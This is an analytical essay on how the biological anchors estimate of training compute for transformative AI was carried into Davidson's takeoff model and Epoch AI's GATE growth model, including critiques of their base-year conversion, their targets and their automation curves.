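# How AI takeoff and growth models reused the biological anchors estimate of training compute

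## The biological anchors estimate and the models that reused it

Biological anchors is a method for forecasting when anyone will be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra developed it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and set it out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She used quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. She then estimated the year someone could first afford that much.

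The document was a draft of over 200 pages, including appendices, according to *Grokking bioanchors*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. One of the draft's outputs is a probability distribution over the computation that training would require. Other researchers have since used that distribution, or a single number from it, in models of how AI spreads through research and the wider economy.

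### FLOP, effective compute and the base year

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication inside a computer. Training an AI system takes so many that researchers write the totals in powers of ten, where 1e23 means a 1 followed by 23 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e27 is four orders of magnitude above 1e23. Cotra puts the training of AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system, at about 1e23 FLOP and around a million dollars. It was the most compute-intensive training run of 2019.

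Training with 1e23 FLOP produces a better model in a later year because algorithms become more efficient. Effective compute accounts for this improvement, which a raw count of operations leaves out. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) defines effective compute as physical compute multiplied by software quality, with the efficiency of 2020 algorithms set to 1.

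Suppose a laboratory has algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 and trains a model with 1e26 physical FLOP. That run counts as 1e27 effective FLOP if the base year is 2020, but as 1e26 if the base year is the year of the run. Changing the base year changes only the unit, so anyone who does this has to rescale the training requirement by the same factor.

### From a training requirement to a date

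Cotra's forecast combines three factors:

- the compute that it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, if researchers had two to five years to work out how to use it;
- the fall in that requirement as algorithms improve;
- the compute that money can buy for one training run, which depends on the price of hardware and on how much the biggest spender will pay.

For each year, she lowers the 2020 requirement to account for better algorithms and compares it with the compute a developer could afford. The requirement is a probability distribution, so the share of it below the affordable amount is the probability that the developer could meet it.

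Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP in 2020, so a training run that required 1e34 FLOP, for example, would have cost about 1e17 dollars, or about a thousand times the world's yearly output. If algorithms became 100 times as efficient and hardware 1,000 times as cheap, the cost would fall to a trillion dollars, which a large government or a very large company might conceivably pay.

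Davidson holds the training requirement fixed at its 2020 level and counts better algorithms as extra "effective compute", so 1e32 physical FLOP with algorithms 100 times better is 1e34 effective FLOP. This method reaches the threshold in the same year as lowering the requirement as algorithms improve.

Cotra extrapolated algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending from simple trendlines. She spent most of her effort estimating the training compute required with 2020 algorithms, which is also the source of most of the uncertainty.

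### Horizon length and the neural network anchors

The hypotheses that Cotra trusted most start from how fast the brain computes. Her central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP per second. She multiplied this by ten, based on how she thought 2020's architectures compared with evolution's, to get 1e16 FLOP per subjective second for a transformative model. A subjective second is a second of experience at human speed, however fast the hardware runs. If such a model resembled existing neural networks, it would have about 3e14 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain.

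The training requirement then follows from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the compute per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. The term K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs, and experiments with earlier models suggest that α is about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much subjective time the model has to run before it gets one meaningful piece of feedback. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a company may have to wait months. The model has to keep computing throughout that time, so a horizon ten times as long means that training takes ten times as much compute.

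Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She split that range into three hypotheses. Short horizons run from 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, with a median of 32 seconds. Medium horizons run from about 17 minutes to a week and a half, with a median of around nine hours. Long horizons extend to 32 years, with a median of about one year. At the short-horizon median, multiplying 1e16 FLOP per second by 32 seconds and about 30 trillion data points gives roughly 1e31 FLOP, her figure for that hypothesis. Her figures for medium and long horizons are 3e34 and 1e38 FLOP, and nearly all of the increase comes from the longer horizons.

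Cotra thought a transformative model might need a horizon of months or years because it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. The standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, is far less efficient. The language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens of text, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet in 2020 it was still much less useful than a person in virtually every job that involves language. Cotra doubted that researchers would write an efficient learning algorithm by hand. She thought they would more likely train a model to become a good learner, a process called meta-learning, in which each data point is a complete episode of mastering something new. Natural selection made animals good learners over generations that each lasted several months or years, so she took that length as the naive default for the horizon.

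She also saw ways around it. Human overseers can reward behaviour now that pays off much later, as parents do with homework. Researchers can break a long decision into short steps of reasoning and train on each step. Some skills also carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's bot for the game Dota, for instance, played games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about two minutes, because its very strong fast-paced tactics made up for its mediocre strategy.

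### The other anchors and the weights

Cotra used biology differently in three further hypotheses. For the *genome anchor*, she kept the brain-based running speed and long horizons of 1 to 32 years but replaced the parameter count with the information in the human genome, about 7.5e8 bytes. With so few parameters, the model needs far less data. She was sceptical, partly because of what the assumptions implied about training a model that learns a new video game as fast as a person does. On her neural network assumptions, this would have cost about $200 million in 2020, which explains why nobody had done it. On the genome assumptions, it would have cost only two or three million dollars, so somebody probably should have done it already.

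The *lifetime anchor* multiplies 1e15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get 1e24 FLOP. Cotra raised this by three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily", because AI systems already needed far more data than a person meets in a lifetime and because babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution. The *evolution anchor* adds up the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied about 1e16 seconds of evolutionary time by about 1e25 FLOP per second to get 1e41 FLOP. The per-second figure assumes that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode worm and that about 1e21 of them were alive at once.

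Each hypothesis has its own wide distribution. Cotra weighted each hypothesis by her probability that the smallest sufficient training run would use roughly as much compute as it predicts.

| Hypothesis | Starting point | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Brain computation from birth to about 32 | 1e28 (1e27 before she marked down low values) | 5% |
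| Neural network, short horizon | Brain speed, feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain speed, parameters equal to bytes in the genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain speed, feedback within hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain speed, feedback within months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
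| More than evolution | None | Not estimated | 10% |

The weights are judgements, and Cotra acknowledged that a reasonable person could choose very different ones. She put 80% on the long-horizon compute requirement, or less, being enough, but could see how someone might say a third.

### The combined distribution

Before combining the hypotheses, Cotra reduced the probability they gave to low compute requirements. Without this adjustment, the lifetime anchor implied a fair chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model for less than AlphaStar cost, and a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. Many companies had that much money, yet AI was not transforming the economy in 2020. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to about zero, left the probabilities above 1e27 FLOP unchanged, and discounted those in between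 on a sliding scale. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and hardly changed the others.

At the other end, she assigned a 10% probability to the possibility that even the compute needed to repeat evolution would not be enough. She thought 25% was defensible but 50% was hard to defend. By her estimate, AlphaStar used less compute than evolution used in one second, yet it was far more capable than the jellyfish-like animals that existed in evolution's first second. Evolution was also wasteful, with huge populations and a noisy signal of fitness. When calculating dates, she treated this 10% as worlds with no transformative AI before 2100, so her model cannot give more than a 90% chance of it this century, whatever happens to hardware or spending.

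Cotra charts the combined distribution but does not state its median, which can be roughly inferred from the weights. The hypotheses that need less compute than the medium-horizon one carry 35% of the probability, and those that need more (including "more than evolution") carry another 35%. The median therefore falls among the medium-horizon values, somewhere around 1e34 to 1e36 FLOP. The spread matters at least as much as the median, because the lifetime and evolution medians are thirteen orders of magnitude apart and the individual distributions have tails beyond both.

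### The forecast and its revision

Cotra's best-guess settings gave about a 46% chance that somebody could afford the necessary compute by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares her inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Epoch AI's review of timeline models lists a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Missing data or unsolved engineering problems could delay an actual system beyond the date when the compute becomes affordable, and a cheaper route could produce one earlier. Cotra guessed that these effects roughly cancelled and gave a median of about 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists medians of 2090 for her conservative estimate and 2040 for her aggressive one.

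In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra changes her forecast from about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050, to 35% by 2036, with a median of about 2040. Her most important reason was that she now required less of the model. She had originally pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine learning research, because the resulting systems would quickly help build the rest. Such systems might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as humans do, which removed her main argument for long horizons. She also gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. Finally, she found that she had underestimated the compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly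 ten.

She also saw some evidence for longer timelines. Language models had found fewer commercial uses than she expected, and the "Chinchilla" scaling result of 2022 had shown that data should grow in proportion to parameters, rather than with the 0.8 power in her formula. A reader in the discussion under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* objected that a discovery about how to train models with less compute can only shorten timelines. Another reader answered that the Chinchilla result raises the compute required if the brain sets the size of the model, but lowers it if the target is a level of performance. The objector found a fixed model size hard to believe, and it does seem an odd assumption when a smaller model with more data might do as well.

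Even the revised median now looks late to many forecasters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits the report with getting the importance of scale right but calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. It says the current debate ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### What happens before the threshold

Cotra forecast when someone would first be able to afford to train a transformative model. Her calculation leaves out earlier systems, which might do a fifth or a half of the work that people do, earn money that pays for larger training runs, and speed up the research that makes those runs cheaper. In her 2022 update, she named this as a gap and credited Tom Davidson with the research to fill it.

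Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI programmed, simulates spending on training, hardware research and software research over time. As the largest training run in the simulation grows, AI takes over more tasks. The model uses the biological anchors distribution for its training requirement and estimates the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

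*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, combines a compute-based account of AI development with a standard model of economic growth. In the model, a planner divides output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital. The share of tasks that AI can perform depends on the compute used to train and run it, and the paper cites Cotra's report as an inspiration for this approach.

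## How the training requirement was carried into later models

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE both adapt their training requirement from Cotra's biological anchors report. Davidson keeps the report's probability distribution but multiplies its compute values by ten. GATE uses a single number, 1e36.5 FLOP by default. Both models also apply the estimate to a more demanding target than Cotra's, and GATE uses a different base year.

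| | Biological anchors report (2020) | Full Takeoff Model (2023) | GATE (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the requirement | Six hypotheses based on biology | The biological anchors distribution, with changes | The biological anchors report |
| Target | Transformative AI | AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks | AI that can automate all tasks in the economy |
| Central value (FLOP) | About 1e35, as Davidson reads it | 1e36 | 1e36.5 |
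| Range (FLOP) | Medians from 1e28 to 1e41, with tails beyond | About the same spread, one order of magnitude higher | 1e33 to 1e41 |
| Probability of needing more than evolution's compute | 10% | 4% | Not included |
| Base year | 2020 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Distribution or point | Distribution | Point for the best guess, distribution for the Monte Carlo analysis | Point |

### Davidson's changes

Davidson takes the median of Cotra's distribution to be 1e35 FLOP. In a footnote to his full *Takeoff speeds report*, he multiplies this by 10 because AGI is harder to build than transformative AI. This gives his best guess of 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

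Transformative AI and AGI are different targets. Davidson describes transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. AGI has to perform virtually every cognitive task, and he counts any part of a job that the brain does as cognitive. A plumber's cognitive tasks, for example, include making sense of what he sees and hears, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from second to second. AGI must also perform these tasks "readily", which means organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. An AI could transform the economy before it met that standard.

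The footnote doesn't derive the factor of ten, but it can be checked against the rest of the model. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI trained with 1e32 effective FLOP can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI trained with 1e36 can perform all of them. The remaining 80% is spread over four orders of magnitude, each adding more tasks than the one before, so the last must add more than 20%. AI trained with 1e35 FLOP, his median for transformative AI, can therefore perform less than 80% of tasks. In a simplified version of the model, he calculates that automating 75% of tasks would multiply GDP by 4 to 60. Most people would call that transformative, so the factor of ten fits his other assumptions.

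One extra order of magnitude fits less well with Cotra's reasoning about horizons, in which moving from a medium to a long horizon raises the training requirement by 3.5 orders of magnitude. It may be far too little if the last cognitive tasks to be automated are those where feedback takes months.

Cotra's 2022 update instead lowered the bar to AI that could automate most machine learning research and so speed up the rest. Davidson had a good reason not to adopt the lower bar, because his model already simulates AI speeding up AI research and would count that acceleration twice. That reason does not apply to her other change, a new short-horizon anchor based on a brain-sized language model. Such a model would need less compute whichever bar is used, and a distribution based on the 2020 weights leaves this anchor out.

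Davidson also cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. In Cotra's method of calculating dates, this would raise the maximum probability of transformative AI this century from 90% to 96%. Cotra had been more open to a probability above 10% than to one below it. A harder target should also make very large requirements more likely, so this cut works in the opposite direction from the extra order of magnitude.

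Cotra argued for a small share mainly because nobody could know much about a training run that large. The evolution anchor is almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond what a developer could reasonably afford in 2020, and she doubted that even experts could be confident that such a run would fail. This uncertainty is a reason to avoid a large number, but it hardly helps in choosing between 10% and 4%. The progress of language models between 2020 and 2023 is probably the better argument for the lower figure.

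Davidson's summary obscures the first change by comparing his median date for AGI, 2043, with a biological anchors date of 2053 and saying that both use the same distribution of training requirements. The results page on the model's website, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives a median requirement of about 1e36 FLOP, so the simulations seem to include the increase. If so, the other parts of his model must account for more than the ten-year difference, because they also had to offset the higher requirement. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also blurs the targets by giving 1e35 FLOP as the requirement for "human-level AI".

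### GATE's single number

The appendix to *GATE* attributes its default of 1e36.5 FLOP to a "rough central estimate" from Cotra. That figure is hard to derive from her distribution. It is about 30 times the median that Davidson read from the same source, and averaging the exponents of her six medians, using her weights, gives about 1e34.5. Epoch AI might have raised the figure for a harder target, as Davidson did, but the appendix mentions no such adjustment.

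GATE's range of 1e33 to 1e41 FLOP also comes from Cotra's distribution, and it excludes more of the low end than the high end. Most of the 25% probability that she gave to the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses lies below GATE's minimum, as do some later proposals, such as 3e29 FLOP. The maximum, 1e41, is the median of the evolution anchor, so the range leaves out about half of that hypothesis's probability and the 10% beyond it, or around 15% in total.

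GATE applies the borrowed estimate most broadly, to the automation of all tasks. The model starts with the world's 3.6 billion workers and does not distinguish cognitive from manual tasks, which its designers acknowledge is a simplification. Full automation therefore includes the work of builders and nurses. Davidson's model covers only cognitive labour, and he says a better model would add a second process in which robotics automates physical labour.

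The training compute required for transformative AI may be enough for AI to learn manual tasks. Cotra's main hypotheses start from the whole brain, which controls the body too, and she wrote that short-horizon networks could probably do dextrous factory work such as tying knots and painting. But in GATE, once AI can perform a task, the number of "digital workers" doing it depends only on the available computation. Manual tasks would also need robots, and a training requirement doesn't include the time it takes to build them.

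The gap between "transformative" and "all" also matters because tasks in GATE are complements, so those that AI cannot yet perform limit total output even when the others are abundant. An AI that did 90% of tasks might well count as transformative, but the economy would still depend on people for the rest. Using Cotra's estimate as the threshold for full automation removes that bottleneck as soon as AI becomes transformative. The default needs some allowance for full automation being harder to reach, but readers cannot tell whether it includes one.

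There is a further change in what the number measures. Cotra estimated training compute alone, while GATE compares its requirement with a combination of training and runtime compute:

capability = C × ι^(1/m)

Here C is the largest training run, in effective FLOP, and ι is how many times more computation the AI may use when it runs. The exponent m is the number of orders of magnitude of runtime compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute. The default values are ι = 1e5 and m = 2, so extra runtime compute can multiply capability by about 300. A training run of 1e34 effective FLOP can then meet the 1e36.5 requirement, although the hardest tasks would take 100,000 times as much computation to run as with a full-sized training run.

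### The missing base-year conversion

Cotra and Davidson both measure the training requirement in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. GATE sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025, so its requirement should be in FLOP with 2025 algorithms. Its starting value for the largest training run, 5e25 FLOP, fits this unit reasonably well because it is an estimate of the physical computation that Google DeepMind used for Gemini Ultra.

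Cotra's training requirement does not fit *GATE* because it should have been lowered to reflect five years of better algorithms. *GATE* does not make this adjustment in the sections that define effective compute and automation, or in the appendix entry for the requirement.

The size of the missing correction depends on how fast algorithms improved. Cotra assumed their efficiency doubled every 2.5 years. Davidson adopted this rate and called it conservative, since most measurements in particular domains showed a doubling every one to two years. Over five years, Cotra's rate gives a factor of 4. If efficiency tripled every year instead, the factor would be 3⁵ = 243, or about 2.4 orders of magnitude.

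Two of GATE's figures fall between these. Its software efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year, and its appendix cites progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year in language models and computer vision.

| Improvement in algorithms, 2020 to 2025 | Factor over five years | Orders of magnitude | 1e36.5 FLOP in 2025 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 4 | 0.6 | 1e35.9 |
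| 70% a year, continuous | 33 | 1.5 | 1e35.0 |
| 0.4 orders of magnitude a year | 100 | 2.0 | 1e34.5 |
| Tripling every year | 243 | 2.4 | 1e34.1 |

All of these corrections fit well within GATE's range, which spans eight orders of magnitude. But they all lower the requirement, so the default is too high by GATE's own accounting. The missing factor of 100 is also large compared with the software progress that GATE allows. By default, algorithms can become at most 10,000 times as efficient after 2025, and the missing factor equals two of those four orders of magnitude.

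GATE's harder target raises the training requirement, which could offset the reduction from algorithmic progress. Davidson's 1e36 already includes an allowance for AGI. Dividing it by 100 for five years of progress gives 1e34 FLOP with 2025 algorithms, 2.5 orders of magnitude below GATE's default. To justify the default, the step from cognitive tasks to all tasks would have to raise the requirement about 300 times.

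Davidson makes a smaller slip of the same kind. He states the 1e36 FLOP requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms in his full report, but in terms of 2022 algorithms on the page *Monte Carlo analysis*. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, the difference is a factor of only 1.7.

A single conversion factor may itself be too simple. A reviewer of Davidson's work, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, argues that better algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. The example compares two neural network designs: the older LSTM and the transformer, which underlies current language models. Published measurements suggest that the two do equally well when trained with about 3.5e18 FLOP. Above that, the transformer improves faster, and the LSTM needs this many times more compute to match it:

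extra compute = (C / 3.5e18)^0.18

where C is the transformer's training compute. The result is about 10 at 1e24 FLOP, roughly the scale of large training runs when the reviewer wrote, and about 1,400 at 1e36. Anyone who measured the saving at the smaller scale and applied it to AGI would understate it by a factor of about 150, on the reviewer's calculation.

This is one change of architecture, and the formula extrapolates the measurements over many orders of magnitude. But the appendix to *GATE* lists the same weakness of effective compute, and gives the example of an innovation that saves a factor of two in a small model and a factor of ten in a very large one. If the reviewer is right, the true correction for GATE's base year is larger than any in the table, because the table's rates come from training runs far smaller than 1e36 FLOP.

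### The ceiling on software efficiency

GATE uses Cotra's work a second time, to help decide how efficient algorithms can ever become. Its designers call the ceiling highly speculative and offer three rough arguments for it:

- A theoretical estimate suggests that about 1e11 FLOP might be enough to train a leading image classifier that actually took 4e21. This leaves room for about ten orders of magnitude of improvement.
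- By Cotra's estimate, a human brain performs about 1e24 FLOP in its first 30 years. This is twelve orders of magnitude below Davidson's median of 1e36 for AGI.
- Algorithms have improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014, and the designers think it more likely than not that they will improve by another four.

The parameter table gives a default ceiling of 1e4, while the text that explains it gives 1e5. Users can choose any value from 50 to 1e8. The default follows the third argument, and even the top of the range is below what the first two suggest.

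The comparison with the brain is weaker than it looks because both figures derive from Cotra's report. Davidson's 1e36 FLOP comes from shifting Cotra's distribution up by a factor of ten. The gap of twelve orders of magnitude is mostly the distance between Cotra's lifetime figure and her other anchors. She adjusted the lifetime figure up to 1e27 FLOP, which reduces the gap to nine orders of magnitude. Converting the 1e36 to 2025 algorithms, as GATE's ceiling requires, would reduce it further.

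The ceiling on algorithmic improvement determines how much physical compute is needed to meet the training requirement. At the default ceiling of 1e4, an effective compute of 1e36.5 FLOP takes at least 1e32.5 physical FLOP, almost seven orders of magnitude more than the starting run. If algorithms could improve by twelve orders of magnitude, 1e24.5 physical FLOP would be enough, which is less than Gemini Ultra used. GATE's physical compute requirement therefore stays large only because its designers gave the brain comparison little weight.

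### The assumption that 2020 algorithms could have been enough

A training requirement "with 2020 algorithms" exists only if some amount of compute would have been enough with those algorithms. Davidson, like Cotra, allows experts two to five years to experiment with the compute. He also assumes that later discoveries only reduce the amount needed. In this framework, AGI comes from improving and scaling up existing machine learning, with no need for a new paradigm.

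He cautions that his model treats compute and software as the inputs to AI and leaves out data and training environments, which could run short. It also assumes that AI capabilities improve smoothly as research effort accumulates. He adds that the biological anchors method estimates the compute needed to train one unified system, whereas a collection of specialised systems, each needing less compute, might reach the same capabilities sooner.

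Davidson notes in the forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that the method allows for the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough. Cotra's original distribution covers this case with the 10% it assigns to requirements beyond evolution. Davidson's 4% leaves less room for it, and GATE's default leaves none, because the requirement is always a finite number.

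Cotra considered that the assumption might fail because stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps that each reduce its errors, could get stuck at solutions that no small step improves, even if a transformative model exists among the possible settings. She saw no strong reason to expect this, since simple versions of the algorithm had already produced many useful abilities, including language modelling. The models of 2020 were poor at learning new skills quickly, but they may just have been too small. On her brain-based estimates, they should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously inconsistent with what they could do.

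The comparison between LSTMs and transformers gives the assumption some support. The fitted curves for the two designs approach the same minimum error, so an LSTM with enough compute could eventually match any transformer, even if the amount needed became absurdly large. There is therefore an exchange rate between old and new FLOP for this kind of improvement.

Other improvements may not be equivalent to any amount of extra compute. The reviewer of Davidson's report gives the example of chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The reviewer considers this a qualitative advance that measures of algorithmic efficiency cannot capture, similar to the step from intuition to deliberate reasoning. Davidson's definition covers this case, because it allows two to five years of experiments and researchers found the technique within about two years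 of 2020. It would not cover an idea that took much longer to find and that no amount of compute could replace.

If AGI depends on an idea like that, its date depends on when someone has the idea, and a compute threshold is little help in predicting that. The reviewer expected the idea to come early and would not have been shocked if a new prompting method or architecture had led to AGI within a few years, using far less than 1e36 FLOP.

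## From a single threshold to a schedule of partial automation

Cotra estimated the training compute needed for one level of AI capability, but a takeoff model also needs an estimate of what AI can do with less. Davidson and GATE therefore each use an automation curve, which gives the share of tasks that AI can perform at each level of effective compute. Both base the top of the curve on Cotra's report. Her report has no equivalent figure for the lower part, so they estimate it from much weaker evidence.

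### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson sets the lower part of his curve with one number, the effective FLOP gap. This is the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks, divided by the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000, so if training AI for all tasks takes 1e36 FLOP, training AI for 20% of them takes 1e32.

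The percentages measure economic value. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so AI that did 20% of the work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. He put the AI of 2023 below 1%.

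He explains the gap with a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and AI is a rising tide. The height of the land at each task is the compute AI needs to do it, and the area the task covers is its economic value. The gap is how far the water has to rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson interpolates between the training compute AI needs to perform 20% of tasks and the compute it needs to perform 100%. The model's code places the intermediate points at fixed fractions of that gap on a logarithmic scale, and extends the curve below 20% in the same way. With his best guesses, automation starts at 1e30 FLOP, and AI can perform 10% of tasks at about 1e31.1 FLOP and 50% at about 1e33.7.

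Extending the curve this way has an odd side effect. Suppose someone raises their estimate for AGI to 1e39 FLOP but still thinks that automating 20% of tasks needs 1e32. The gap between the two grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, which stretches the whole curve and lowers the start of automation from 1e30 to 1e28.5 FLOP. The easiest tasks now need about 30 times less compute because the hardest ones need more, and there is no obvious reason for this to happen in reality.

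### Evidence for four orders of magnitude

The training requirement for AGI limits how wide the gap can be. When Davidson wrote, the largest training run, for Google's language model PaLM, had used about 3e24 FLOP, and PaLM could do far less than 20% of cognitive tasks. The requirement for 20% must therefore be higher than 3e24 FLOP. If AGI needs 1e36 FLOP, the gap must be smaller than 1e36 / 3e24, or about 11.5 orders of magnitude (Davidson rounds it to 12).

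He then lowered this limit to nine orders of magnitude, because he doubted that a run 300 times larger, at 1e27 FLOP, would be enough for 20% of tasks. He also extrapolated AI revenue, which doubled about every two years, a period in which training runs grew about tenfold. Even if the systems of 2022 could have done 1% of tasks, reaching 20% would take more than four doublings and over 3e28 FLOP. That would limit the gap to 7.5 orders of magnitude. His summary gives 7.5 as the limit implied by the 3e24 run, which looks like a mistake.

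A lower compute requirement for AGI leaves less room for a large gap. Davidson's best guess for the gap is two to three orders of magnitude if AGI needs only 1e30 FLOP, and five to six if it needs 1e38 or more. His Monte Carlo analysis includes a positive correlation between the requirement and the gap.

Within these limits he considers several kinds of evidence and rates how much weight each deserves, from 1 to 5.

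| Evidence | Gap it suggests (orders of magnitude) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| How AI's training needs differ between domains | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| How AI improves with compute within one domain | About 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ among humans | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Brain size and ability among animals | About 3 | 2 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

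GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, with a factor of 100 from more FLOP and a factor of three from better algorithms. Davidson guessed that, once AI could do 20% of language tasks, two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would let it do all of them. Together, these would require about 1e5 times as much effective compute, or five orders of magnitude more. He lowered this to four because training that follows newer scaling laws uses compute more efficiently, then raised it back to about five because language is only part of cognitive work. The estimate depends on his impression of two systems that were both far below human level, and he acknowledges that people may be poor at judging differences between minds much weaker than their own.

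He also used the researcher Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of how GPT models would score on various benchmarks. The easiest benchmark passed 90% with about four orders of magnitude less compute than the hardest. Davidson subtracted one order of magnitude for better scaling, then added two because researchers pick benchmarks that suit existing models, while paid work is much more varied. The result is again five orders of magnitude, but his adjustments together are nearly as large as the original spread.

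Some tasks may also need a kind of training that takes more compute. AlphaStar, which was trained partly by reinforcement learning, had about as many parameters as the language model GPT-1, but its training took 2e23 FLOP, while GPT-1's took 1e19. If some tasks need training like AlphaStar's, the gap could be several orders of magnitude wider.

The game of Go suggests a much smaller figure. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 points below the world's best player on the Elo rating scale, and AlphaGo gained 300 to 700 points with each doubling of training compute. AI could therefore cross that range with four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude more compute. Davidson treats this as an underestimate because Go is a single game.

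Studies of human brains suggest that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A brain ten times as large would add about 110 points, because it takes about 24 successive increases of 10% to reach a factor of ten. If training compute grows with the square of model size, a model ten times as large needs 100 times the compute. Davidson thought that going from an IQ of 45 to 155 would be enough to cross the gap, which makes the gap two orders of magnitude of training compute.

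Different assumptions shrink the gap further. A person with a larger brain does not get more years of experience, so training compute might grow only in proportion to brain size. With this assumption and a narrower IQ range of 70 to 125, the gap is half an order of magnitude. No two healthy adults have brains that differ in size by a factor of ten, so all of these figures go far beyond the data, and Davidson himself calls the extrapolation heroic. It also ignores the uneven abilities of machines. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. Davidson settled on a gap of two to three orders of magnitude.

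Comparisons with animals are even looser. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software". This implies a gap of one to two orders of magnitude if chimpanzees can do just under 20% of tasks. If rats could be selectively bred to do 20%, the gap would be four to six orders of magnitude. Davidson finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

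**Horizon length.** If training with feedback every second is enough for 20% of tasks, but AGI needs feedback spread over a year, the gap in training compute is at least a factor of 30 million (the number of seconds in a year), or 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson thinks horizons of about ten seconds and a month are more likely, which gives a gap of about five orders of magnitude. This argument is the closest to Cotra's own reasoning. Her short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which would be the gap if short-horizon models could do 20% of the work and the rest needed long horizons. Davidson gave the argument little weight because he was unsure that horizon length is a useful concept.

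Organisations may struggle to use an AI that can do only part of a job. An AI that writes presentations from a well-formatted plan saves little time if someone first has to produce the plan in that format. Davidson illustrates this with 100 small tasks, where each job requires 90 of them. If an employer can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of those 90, AI will have little effect for a long time and then affect nearly every job at once. His definition of "readily" strengthens the argument because it gives organisations only a year to rearrange their work.

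Davidson does not say exactly how he combined this evidence. A weighted average of the five numerical estimates in the table, using 5 for horizon length and 2.5 for human brain size, is about 4.2. The difficulty of partial automation would lower it slightly. His best guess of 4 is therefore roughly a compromise between the AI evidence, which suggests 5, and the biological evidence, which suggests 2 or 3. He would not be surprised by any value from 1 to 8.

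### GATE's curve

The designers of *GATE* took the idea of the gap from Davidson but used a simpler curve:

share of tasks = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here C is capability in effective FLOP, T is the requirement for automating all tasks (1e36.5 by default), and f₀ is the share of tasks that computers could already automate in 2025, which the designers put at 10%. C₀ is where that share starts to rise. Between C₀ and T, every tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share of tasks.

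To set C₀, users choose a "FLOP gap fraction", which measures the gap as a fraction of the distance from the largest training run of 2025 to full automation:

FLOP gap fraction = (C(100%) − C(20%)) / (C(100%) − C(initial))

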